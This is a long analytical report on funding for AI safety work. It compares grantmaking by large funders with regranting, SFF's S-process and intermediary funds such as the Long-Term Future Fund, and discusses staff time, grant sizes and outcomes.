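The call has no deadline, but Coefficient Giving may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. Offering $200 million while limiting reading time fits a funder with plenty of money and few people to judge how to spend it. If some founders come forward themselves, staff may also spend fewer hours searching, but they still have to work out which founders can run an organization.

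### Who is left looking for a way in

By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's open calls covered training, events and other ways of building the field, and it promised decisions within three months. It had handed its career grants to BlueDot in September. It had no call specifically for people who had a technical or governance research project but didn't want to found an organization.

Other funders accept unsolicited applications, but they have much less money. Of the bulletin's 13 funders, the six that take general applications expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total for all 13. The 8% excludes Coefficient Giving's calls and its fieldbuilding team's general application, so it somewhat understates the opportunities to apply. Still, most of the money belongs to funders that usually find their own grantees, so a researcher they don't know has to get their attention first.

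*We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that large funders are suited to big grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, and that many small projects and independent researchers are left out. Its team was promoting a service for those applicants, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap, but the results of their first round partly support the argument. They screened out 143 of 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. The $1 million available paid for 33 projects, averaging about $30,000 each.

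At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. At the same average size, funding them would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly as much as one average grant from Coefficient Giving's 2025 lists. Reviewers had already assessed these projects, so money was the limit here. An endorsed project might not meet Coefficient Giving's bar, but checking the 58 would take little work.

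Independent researchers also lost support from the Long-Term Future Fund well before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. BlueDot's many small grants replace some of that support. Its larger programmes offer up to $200,000, but they are for people changing career or starting a new project, so they don't suit an independent researcher who has already changed career and wants a second year's salary very well.

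Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever went to a new organization, so being new does not rule out funding. But Geoffrey Irving was already well known in alignment research, and Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so the funder had less vetting to do. An unknown founder with an equally good plan would need more of a grantmaker's time and would find it harder to get.

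### What became of $250,000

The programme now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) shows what such founders can achieve. It pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and grew out of a student side project to which Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019. The students had links to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, so they weren't complete strangers to the field. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff at the time.

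MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy credits graduates of MATS and similar programmes with contributions to several areas of safety research. The 80% figure doesn't measure what MATS added, because such a selective programme admits many people who would have entered the field anyway. Still, a programme of this size is a good result for an initial $250,000 grant and the larger ones that followed.

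Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told this story, knowing how it ended, to illustrate that many of the funder's most important grantees didn't look important at the start. *Regranting in 2026* gives another success story, also chosen in hindsight. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. The announcement cites Resolution's $160 million grant as part of the success, but that grant mainly shows that another funder was impressed.

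Successes chosen in hindsight can still help us judge how many failed grants one success would justify. Suppose that only one in a hundred grants of $250,000 leads to something like MATS. The hundred grants would cost $25 million, slightly less than the $25.6 million Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot in a single three-year grant in 2025. That might be worth the money. But at 40 hours each, the hundred grants would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one grantmaker's working time, not counting time spent on applicants who were turned down.

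So the MATS story is a better argument for finding a quick way to review small grants than for having senior grantmakers investigate each one. Coefficient Giving already has the names of its grantees, so it could work out how often such grants succeed by checking what happened after every first grant below, say, $300,000 from 2019 to 2021. This would also show whether the failures had anything in common that a quick review could have caught.

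### The bar and Good Ventures' restrictions

A shortage of staff doesn't explain every rejection. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. That could mean the proposals fall below its funding bar, or that a grantmaker who spends the week on a $70 million grant has no time for a good $100,000 one. The two explanations are hard to separate because scarce staff time raises the bar for any grant that takes long to investigate.

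For well-known organizations, the funder's bar is the more likely explanation. Scott Alexander named five groups he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, so its staff evidently knew who they were. Some of the groups may have been waiting for a renewal, though.

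Good Ventures' restrictions are a different kind of limit. The December 2024 forum post argued that the foundation had recently stopped funding several categories of work and wasn't fully funding others. The reasons varied a great deal:

- Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns.
- Many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20, didn't want to look as if an American organization was influencing them.
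- Open Philanthropy had decided that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave, was below its bar.

Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would make little difference to any of these. The post's author guessed that many organizations in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they seemed to face a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Both numbers are one person's estimates, and the field has far more money now, but the reasoning is sound. If the main donor leaves a category, the remaining donors will run out of money before they run out of good projects.

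Coefficient Giving makes a similar claim about its own recommendations in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last grants the foundation would make. It gives three reasons: outside donors can support areas and organizations that Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund, a wider group of donors makes a stronger coalition behind AI safety, and the field still has too little money.

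This was an appeal for donors, and part of the multiple reflects who is giving rather than what the project achieves. A think tank that needs independence gains more from a second donor's $100,000 than from the same amount from Good Ventures. But if the claim is even roughly right, the foundation was leaving opportunities well above its margin short of money. A shortage of staff to find projects can't explain that, because Coefficient Giving's staff had already found these opportunities and were recommending them to other people.

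Limited staff capacity may help explain why other donors hadn't filled the gap, because someone has to find wealthy people, learn what they care about and investigate the grants they might make. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, more than double the year before. If an outside donor's $1 million does as much good as $2 million to $5 million of Good Ventures' marginal spending, an hour spent advising that donor could be worth more than an hour spent on another Good Ventures grant, but the same few experienced people would often have to do both.

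## Regranting and part-time recommenders

Many people who would never work full-time for a funder still come across good projects, for example because they supervise students, run a research group or have a friend with an idea. Regranting gives these people their own budget to make grants from, usually while they keep another job. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead asks temporary recommenders to evaluate a shared set of applications.

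### From budget to payment

Manifund pools money from donors who care about AI safety but don't know the field well, and chooses regrantors to give it out. For its 2025 programme, it looks for regrantors with good judgement about people and projects, enough time to search, and contacts the other regrantors lack (Manifund, 2025). Each regrantor gets a budget of $100,000 or more. Manifund mostly avoids people who already make grants professionally, because they have other ways to get a project funded.

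The regrantor then finds something to fund, such as a former student's idea or a proposal that a stranger has posted on Manifund's website. The regrantor talks to the applicant, decides how much to give without needing a committee's agreement, and publishes the reasons.

Many recipients are individuals or new groups without charitable status, and most charitable giving accounts can't pay them directly. Manifund therefore acts as their fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money on a project's behalf. It also gets the grant agreement signed and sends the money, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. In urgent cases the money can arrive within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. Staff at the FTX Future Fund, which ran a much larger scheme in 2022, also checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They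 usually finished within 72 hours because they weren't investigating the whole case again.

Regranting saves the main funder the hours that go into finding a project, getting to know the people and writing up the case for funding it. The funder still has to choose the regrantors, check for conflicts of interest and pay everyone, and many small grants mean a lot of paperwork.

Manifund wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on regranting. If its 13 regrantors had each spent exactly five hours a month from April 2025 to June 2026, they would have spent 975 hours on 146 grants worth about $2 million, or nearly seven hours per grant and about $2,000 per hour. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year, Muehlhauser's low estimate for a new hire, directs more than seven times as much per hour. But Manifund's regrantors have other jobs, so they would otherwise have spent most of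 those hours on something other than grantmaking. In theory, delegation helps most in that situation.

### The FTX Future Fund

The largest trial of regranting in this field lasted less than a year. The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as one of several priorities. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) argued that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It started with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people could suggest grants through a short form but had no budget.

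*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compared regranting with the fund's open call and with grants the fund's own staff had found. The mean grant sizes in the table are calculated from the update's totals.

| Route | Grants | Total | Mean grant | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $180,000 | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 15, worth $5 million |
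| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1, worth $5 million |

Staff gave out the most money, but regrantors made the largest number of AI grants. Many of these were small. Over 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety. One larger regrant provided up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. Across all causes, 11 of the 168 regrants accounted for about three-quarters of the money.

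The fund was most enthusiastic about regranting. It estimated that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even including setup time. The open call had drawn over 1,700 applications in three weeks. Staff could reject most of them quickly, but spent much of their time debating borderline cases. They thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

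A forum user, Dominik Peters, asked whether this comparison counted the regrantors' own time. The estimate per dollar covers only the fund's team, so it shows how much staff time the fund saved, and the total effort may have been much greater. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum user, pointed out that open calls also take more of applicants' time. The fund did not report hours for its staff-led grants, which were so large that they may well have taken the least time per dollar.

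Beckstead and colleagues thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even if they had deferred less to the regrantors. But they wouldn't have known about most of the projects without the regrantors. If they were right, the regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by judging them differently. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

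More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while some very active ones had spent all their money and received more. A funder planning a similar scheme should therefore expect far less help than the number of regrantors suggests. The fund also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the reward depended on whether its own staff later funded the same projects. This encourages regrantors to look for grants, but it also gives them a reason to pick projects the staff will like, which works against the aim of finding projects the staff would miss.

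The fund planned to review the grants' quality after the trial ended in the autumn. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund shut down. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, citing Reuters, described some recipients who had no funding and others who feared they would have to return money they had received. The fund had spread its decisions among more than a hundred people, but all its money came from one source. Dealing with the fund's failure also took up the time of grantmakers elsewhere, including Cotra's first few months of making grants at Open Philanthropy.

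Parker Whitfill, a forum user, had suggested that researchers compare the results of different kinds of grantmaker, since the fund had partly randomized who received a budget. They would have needed to assess both the grants and the rejected applications several years later. The early figures show that regranting saved the fund time, but not whether the projects went well.

### Manifund's small grants

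Manifund began its programme the following year, on a much smaller scale. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. In the cycle that began in 2025, about half of the 146 grants were for roughly $5,000 or less. They paid for things like a trip to a conference or a few months of programming. But eight projects received more than half of the money, led by the research group Forethought with $365,000.

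*Regranting in 2026* sets a minimum fundraising target of $2 million for the next programme, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors. With $5 million, Manifund would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, leaving some money for top-ups. It has also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to donate through the programme and choose the grants themselves. This could suit employees of AI companies, who know the field and may soon be able to sell their shares.

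*Regranting in 2026* picks out several early successes besides Timaeus.

| Recipient | Regranted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long | $7,200 in 2023 | He founded Eleos AI, which studies AI consciousness and welfare and has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | It built software for studying the inner workings of AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 in 2023 | He released tools for the same kind of research and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
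| WMDP | $190,000 in 2024 | Its creators used the money for a set of about 3,600 questions that tests AI models for knowledge useful in making weapons |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | It grew from eight people to about forty and tests models for deceptive behaviour |

Long's grant, which paid for five weeks of his work, is the kind that would take a large funder far too much time per dollar. The regrantor, Joel Becker, noticed that Long had good ideas ready to test but was unsure whether to ask for money. Apollo is a weaker example because it had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, as Manifund acknowledges.

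Manifund also tried to value the Timaeus grant as if it were an investment. It estimated that the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date. But the calculation relies on a later funder's $160 million commitment to Resolution, the organization Timaeus joined. A grant that size covers future costs, so it doesn't measure how much good Timaeus has done or how much of that good depended on Manifund.

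Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, was more cautious, although he worked for Manifund. He thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding, but that the early money let it start several months sooner. Starting a few months earlier may be worth $143,000, particularly if AI is advancing quickly, but it is a much smaller benefit than the organization's existence.

He also reviewed a less impressive grant, $9,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. The 2024 edition seemed as thorough as the previous one, but it attracted less attention, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, was less convinced than Richardson that it was a particularly good use of money. Manifund needs more reviews of grants like this one, preferably chosen at random, because a list of the best results doesn't show how the typical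 $5,000 was spent.

Publishing the reasons for a grant can help the recipient raise more. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 to the survey's funding after one of its grantmakers read about it in a forum post. Regrantors influence one another in the same way. Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and two of its three other backers added money partly because of his endorsement, so the four opinions were not all independent.

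### How the S-process divides money

SFF's recommenders don't get separate budgets to spend as they please. An applicant usually has to win a small advance, called a Speculation Grant, before entering the full round, which takes six to eight months. People chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser decide on these advances, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

In the full round, each recommender estimates how much good each further dollar to each applicant would do. The estimates usually fall as a grant grows, because the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the third only for nicer offices. Tallinn similarly states how much he values letting each recommender direct a further dollar. The algorithm gives the next turn to the recommender he values most at that point, and the money goes where that recommender thinks it will do the most good.

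Suppose Tallinn has $600,000 and two recommenders, Anna and Ben, and the algorithm gives out $100,000 at a time (the real steps are much smaller). The invented numbers below show the value of each successive $100,000.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna on a research lab | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Anna on a training course | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna on a newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
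| Ben on the lab | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the course | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben on the newsletter | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Tallinn on money Anna directs | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Tallinn on money Ben directs | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Anna takes the first two turns because Tallinn's values for her, 10 and 8, are higher than his 7 for Ben. She uses them to give the lab $200,000. Ben goes next and gives the newsletter $100,000. On her third turn, Anna values more money for the lab at only 5 and the first $100,000 for the course at 6, so she gives $100,000 to the course.

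Ben would have valued that first payment to the course at 7. Now that Anna has made it, a second is worth only 4 to him, so he gives the newsletter another $100,000. Anna takes the last turn and gives to the lab again. The lab ends up with $300,000, the newsletter with $200,000 and the course with $100,000.

If Tallinn had averaged the two recommenders' values, each project would have received $200,000. Averaging helps the course because both recommenders quite like it. The S-process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, such as the lab and the newsletter. SFF also gives some turns to a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's values, so projects with moderate but broad support aren't entirely left out. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

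The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and recommended $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million that SFF had expected. About $29 million of this was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The 2024 round recommended $19 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Nearly $10 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money from other donors.

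The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders were divided into three groups, a main one and two with a special interest in fairness or freedom, but they could fund applications outside their own area. One group can make a large difference to an applicant's funding. The three freedom recommenders directed almost $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety organization, while the six main recommenders directed $46,000. The smaller amount doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of the institute, because recommenders have less reason to fund an organization when others have already given it plenty.

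### Scott Alexander's objection

Alexander asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted the work. He took Hazell's answer to mean that grantmakers needed six or more years of experience, which some SFF recommenders may lack. He later doubted that Coefficient Giving needed scarce specialists if SFF's temporary recommenders could direct millions of dollars well after a month or two, and thought SFF should stop if they couldn't.

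Hazell explained that he had meant senior people were scarcer, not that every grantmaker had to be senior. Muehlhauser gave four reasons good organizations stayed short of money: some wanted independence from Coefficient Giving, some fell below its bar for further funding, some had new plans that nobody had checked, and some were waiting for a renewal. He added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because a group that seemed short of money might have just won a large grant.

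Muehlhauser also thought Alexander was comparing different kinds of work. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants went to groups that had applied, whereas he wanted to use most of his new staff time for active grantmaking. That can take half a year of persuading someone to start an organization, which is hard for an SFF recommender who leaves after two months.

SFF's results support part of this reply. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.1 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, which are four of the five groups that Alexander thought could each use another $10 million. More than $1.5 million of the roughly $2.8 million total came as matching pledges. This record suggests that part-time recommenders can make grants of this size, but it is weaker evidence that they could safely give the same groups ten times as much.

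SFF's recommenders still direct a lot of money for the time they spend. Dividing the round's $34.3 million among twelve people gives $2.9 million each. Even if they had worked full-time for two months, that would be a rate of about $17 million a year, in the same range as the estimates for full-time grantmakers. The real rate is lower than this suggests, because SFF's staff and the people who award Speculation Grants do some of the work.

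In his reply, Muehlhauser explains why Coefficient Giving wants permanent staff to look for founders, but not why permanent staff must also do all the reading. The unchecked plans and delayed renewals are a backlog of work on existing grantees. Part-time reviewers might do much of it, leaving grantmakers more time for work that has to be done by full-time staff. Another commenter, David T, called outside reviewers the standard way to relieve this kind of shortage, though he thought it might be hard to find AI specialists who were truly independent. Grantees might also share less with a funder that showed their private plans to temporary reviewers.

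The S-process needs less management than a team of employees. If Tallinn is unsure about a recommender, he can put a lower value on letting that person direct money, while a funder with doubts about an employee has to supervise and train them. Experienced managers are scarce, so Coefficient Giving could try the S-process with its simpler renewals before deciding how many more people to hire.

SFF and Coefficient Giving may also have different shortages. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that SFF's recommenders would make if they had more than Tallinn's money. People have already spent the time evaluating these grants, so only the money is missing. Muehlhauser doubted some of SFF's choices, and Coefficient Giving could test those doubts with fairly little work by investigating a sample from SFF's list and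 seeing how often it disagreed.

### New people or acquaintances

Regrantors' personal connections are both the main reason to use regrantors and the main risk. Evan Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who led the project that became Timaeus, so he knew more about Hoogland's ability than a stranger could have learned from an application. Manifund encourages this, and would rather Hubinger fund researchers he has mentored than the training programme where he met them. But someone with an equally good idea who has never met a regrantor may have no way to show it.

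Some of Manifund's money reaches people or places that large funders might overlook. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Neuronpedia found its regrantors by posting a proposal on Manifund's website, where anyone can apply.

However, about 30% of the money in the 2025 cycle went to three established projects: Forethought, AI Digest and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. These projects may have needed the money, but SFF already knew about them, since their organizations also appear in its 2025 results.

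Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) suggests that the next group will know many of the same people. At least 15 of the 34 people on its wish list have been Manifund regrantors before, and four are founders or researchers who received early regrants. The category for people with unusual networks has only one person, who works at Constellation, the research centre that runs the Astra Fellowship. Manifund admits it needs more such people. Until it finds them, regranting will mostly reach people who are new to funders but already known to someone in the field.

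The Future Fund's open call didn't solve this problem. Staff had hoped it would attract outside founders, such as technology entrepreneurs interested in reducing catastrophic risks, but most of the promising applications came from people already in effective altruism or the fund's areas of interest. One commenter, Locke_USA, thought three weeks was too short for outsiders with jobs to develop a good idea, so a longer call might have done better.

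Conflicts of interest are common in such a small field. Thomas Larsen, a Manifund regrantor, works at the AI Futures Project. In May 2025, three fellow regrantors gave his team $5,000 each. The next month he gave $10,000 to Lightcone and disclosed a conflict of interest. Another regrantor who funded Lightcone said publicly that she was working with it. The amounts are small, and nothing suggests that anyone traded favours, but these people can easily end up judging one another's work. Public explanations help outsiders notice such ties, but only when regrantors disclose them.

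The Future Fund didn't publish a list of its regrantors. When a forum user asked for one, Ryan Carey argued that publishing one would make the system easy to game. Another commenter, Gavin, worried that regrantors would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, but acknowledged that secrecy could encourage nepotism. Secrecy also prevents strangers from approaching regrantors they don't know exist. Gavin pointed out that the open call had partly made up for this, but the fund had no plans to run another soon.

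Letting people make grants alone also makes harmful grants more likely, because a project needs only one supporter. The Future Fund's staff stopped some grants that looked harmful or inappropriate. They said there were few of these, though they may have rejected some good grants out of caution. At Manifund, a regrantor can back projects that an employer wouldn't want to endorse publicly. This is useful when the employer is worried only about its reputation, but it removes a safeguard if the employer has noticed a real danger.

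SFF recommenders can publicly object to a grant ("disendorse" it) but can't veto it. SFF's list of 2025 recommendations includes two grants that recommenders objected to. Two or more disendorsed the $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and one or more disendorsed the $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.

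## Funding through intermediary organizations

A large funder can give one sum to an intermediary that has its own application form, reviewers and payment system, and let it make many small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so it helped pay for hundreds of grants that its own staff didn't have to investigate.

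Funding through intermediaries helped Open Philanthropy reach projects it would have missed. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its sister fund had supported projects that she and her colleagues often thought valuable but hadn't come across.

The funder still has to judge the intermediary. It needs to know how the reviewers choose grants, what they do when an applicant is a friend, and whether the organization can pay people legally and on time. The funder could read a sample of applications, including rejected ones, and see how often it would have decided differently. If it always agreed with the intermediary, the arrangement would be saving staff time but not correcting the funder's mistakes.

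### Who chooses the recipients

A specialist fund like the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) chooses grants itself, while a donor adviser investigates possible grants and leaves the choice to the donor. Longview Philanthropy does both. Founders Pledge, another adviser that makes grants, gave $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Coefficient Giving was already a main supporter of FAR.AI, so the grant shows that an adviser can bring in new money without finding new people to fund.

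Donors have to evaluate each fund as well as the organization that runs it. In the discussion of *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, one commenter endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which they expected to support unfocused work. The grantmaker who runs the Digital Sentience Fund replied that they shared the commenter's goal but might disagree about how to reach it.

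The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools money from several funders and selects projects on their behalf. At its usual grant sizes, its budget could pay for as few as 27 projects or more than 500. OpenAI, one of the funders, didn't have to assess the proposals. The arrangement also made the selection somewhat more independent of OpenAI, which is useful because people might reasonably distrust an AI company's choice of who studies AI safety.

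Training programmes act partly as funders, because they decide who gets a paid start in the field. For each cohort of about 100, MATS turns away at least 1,300 people. Those decisions affect later grants. Linch Zhang's *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), an appeal for donations, quotes the fund manager Oliver Habryka on the many MATS participants who were asking the LTFF for money to continue their research. He thought their applications were better than usual. Anyone who applied to the LTFF after being rejected by MATS would have had to compete with them, probably without a project already under way.

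The LTFF gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, so it helped create the urgent applications it received a year later. A funder that pays for training should expect more people to need grants afterward, and someone has to review their applications.

BlueDot trains people and makes grants, including the career grants it took over from Coefficient Giving. Its staff may already know an applicant from a course, which leaves them less vetting to do. But one organization's opinion of a newcomer can then affect both their training and their first grant.

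### EA Grants and a committee of advisers

Intermediaries can run short of administrators as well as reviewers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started EA Grants in 2017 to fund individuals and new projects, usually with less than $60,000 each. Staff ran it alongside other jobs until Nicole Ross took over in December 2018. Ross (2019) describes finding no orderly record of who had applied, whom CEA had rejected and whom it still owed money. Staff had sometimes promised grants verbally. At least one person waited about a year for a promised payment, and delays left some recipients with financial or career difficulties.

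Ross spent most of her first nine months fixing these problems and made 11 grants worth about $150,000. By then CEA could usually pay within a month. But she doubted that EA Grants was distinctive enough to continue and expected to send applicants to EA Funds, where some of them were applying anyway.

One commenter argued that CEA's announcements had led donors and applicants to overestimate the money available for new projects. If so, EA Grants may have discouraged other funders from filling a gap that it left open. An intermediary that discourages other funders in this way can do more harm than a funder that openly refuses small grants.

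*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that Open Philanthropy found it hard to choose the right size for grants to its largest grantees in effective altruism. It also didn't understand these organizations well enough to provide the oversight it thought they needed, given how much of their funding it supplied. So it formed a small committee of staff and outside advisers, who read the grantees' materials, discussed them, and each proposed how to divide a set budget. Members could also vote to save some of the budget.

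Open Philanthropy then averaged the committee members' proposals. If one of five members wanted to give a group $1 million more than the others did, the group got an extra $200,000, whereas a majority vote would have added nothing. The committee made decisions less dependent on one programme officer, but it probably didn't save much time, because several people had to consider the same organizations. Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two of its own teams in February 2022.

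Open Philanthropy also warned that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organizations more deeply than it had. Someone who gives to a group because a large funder supports it may be relying on an investigation that nobody had time to do.

### Small grants and part-time managers

Large funders left small grants to the LTFF partly because such grants take so much time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains that evaluating small grants or replying within weeks is rarely practical at large funders' scale. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from 2021 to 2023, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals. It later became the only one that accepted applications for anything at any time.

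EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients from the fund's spring round, an average of about $42,000. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after applications closed, so the managers reopened them for two weeks. Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety, and wrote that with even slightly more time he would probably have talked to Lummis more. He accepted less checking partly because the grant was small and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

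The managers relied heavily on other people's opinions. Habryka doubted the research direction of Alex Turner, a doctoral student, and wouldn't have recommended $30,000 for him without endorsements from researchers Habryka trusted. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended three grants of $30,000 for theoretical research and left researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to assess the results. The institute received $50,000 in the same round. Zhu disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of the three grantees.

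Deferring to others seems to have worked in Turner's case. The fund supported him several more times, and by 2023 Habryka thought these grants were probably among its best recent ones, though he still disagreed with much of the research. He would have passed them up if he had relied only on his own view of the subject.

CEA, which hosted the fund, also had to approve each grant. It turned down one $20,000 recommendation on legal grounds and later rejected a revised version as outside the fund's scope. It was still considering a $28,000 recommendation when a private donor funded it. A private donor also funded the $20,000 one.

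The fund grew quickly after that. The table combines figures from Bergal's reflections and a later payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Share approved | Amount | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million | $35,000 |
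| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $5.4 million for the 141 grants paid | $38,000 |

The payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 gives a higher acceptance rate of 37%, or 50% excluding applications that managers rejected immediately. The 37% rate probably leaves out undecided or withdrawn applications, because the report's monthly figures add up to nearly 1,200 applications.

The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) mean grant hardly changed, so the fund could spend more only by making more grants. Coefficient Giving could increase its spending in 2026 with a few very large grants, but the LTFF existed to make small ones.

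Its managers had only about one to three hours for each of the 878 applications. The fund had about five managers at a time, who generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week each, or 780 to 2,600 hours a year in total. Counting all nine permanent and guest managers listed in mid-2023 raises the upper figure to about five hours per application. Five managers would have directed roughly $3,500 to $12,000 per hour of work, less than a full-time grantmaker who directs $30 million a year but more than Manifund's regrantors.

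### Where the shortage went

Delegation brought in people who wouldn't have worked full-time for a large funder. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, for instance, reviewed grants for the LTFF alongside their own research. But both left while Bergal was there, and she says managers generally left because they wanted to prioritize their other work. She wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on grantmaking, which made her less persuasive when she tried to recruit them.

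Bergal had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. She thought this had greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that other funders didn't see. But managers could no longer plan for one busy period per round, and had to track many separate deadlines. When FTX collapsed, applications increased, each decision became harder, and at least one manager was too busy dealing with the consequences to do much else.

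The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but its mean across all years was 54 days, so some applicants waited far longer than most. Usually only one manager examined an application before Bergal, the fund's chair, gave a second opinion. She spent more time on each application when that manager was new, so high turnover took up her time.

Bergal was also working at Open Philanthropy, so some of the work it had delegated came back to one of its own employees, although she did it as a volunteer. The fund gave the field more hours for reading applications, but it still needed an experienced person to supervise the readers, and Bergal filled that role.

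In 2023, the LTFF ran short of money as well. It had raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, and its managers estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. By 3 July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve and was spending about that much each month. It put on hold the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, expected the LTFF to receive $120,000 a month in donations. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to a limit, so the fund would have $360,000 a month for good projects that needed $1 million a month. Over six months, the shortfall would be $3.84 million, which another $1.27 million in donations would cover once matched.

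Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million. Zhang no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months. Finding staff took longer than raising money. Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time by spring 2024, and in that year's payout report urged Lawrence Chan, a part-time guest manager, to do the same.

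An applicant couldn't easily tell whether a shortage of money or of staff was causing a delay. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one person who applied at the end of April said they had heard nothing after four months and two emails. The person who replied apologized for missing the emails. Another commenter had met an applicant who didn't know the fund was putting grants on hold. Telling applicants that there is no money also takes staff time.

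Slow or poor communication can harm the field beyond the grant in question. A commenter on Parikh's update wrote that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to shut down an organization called AI Safety Support. They gave no details, and Parikh apologized and invited feedback.

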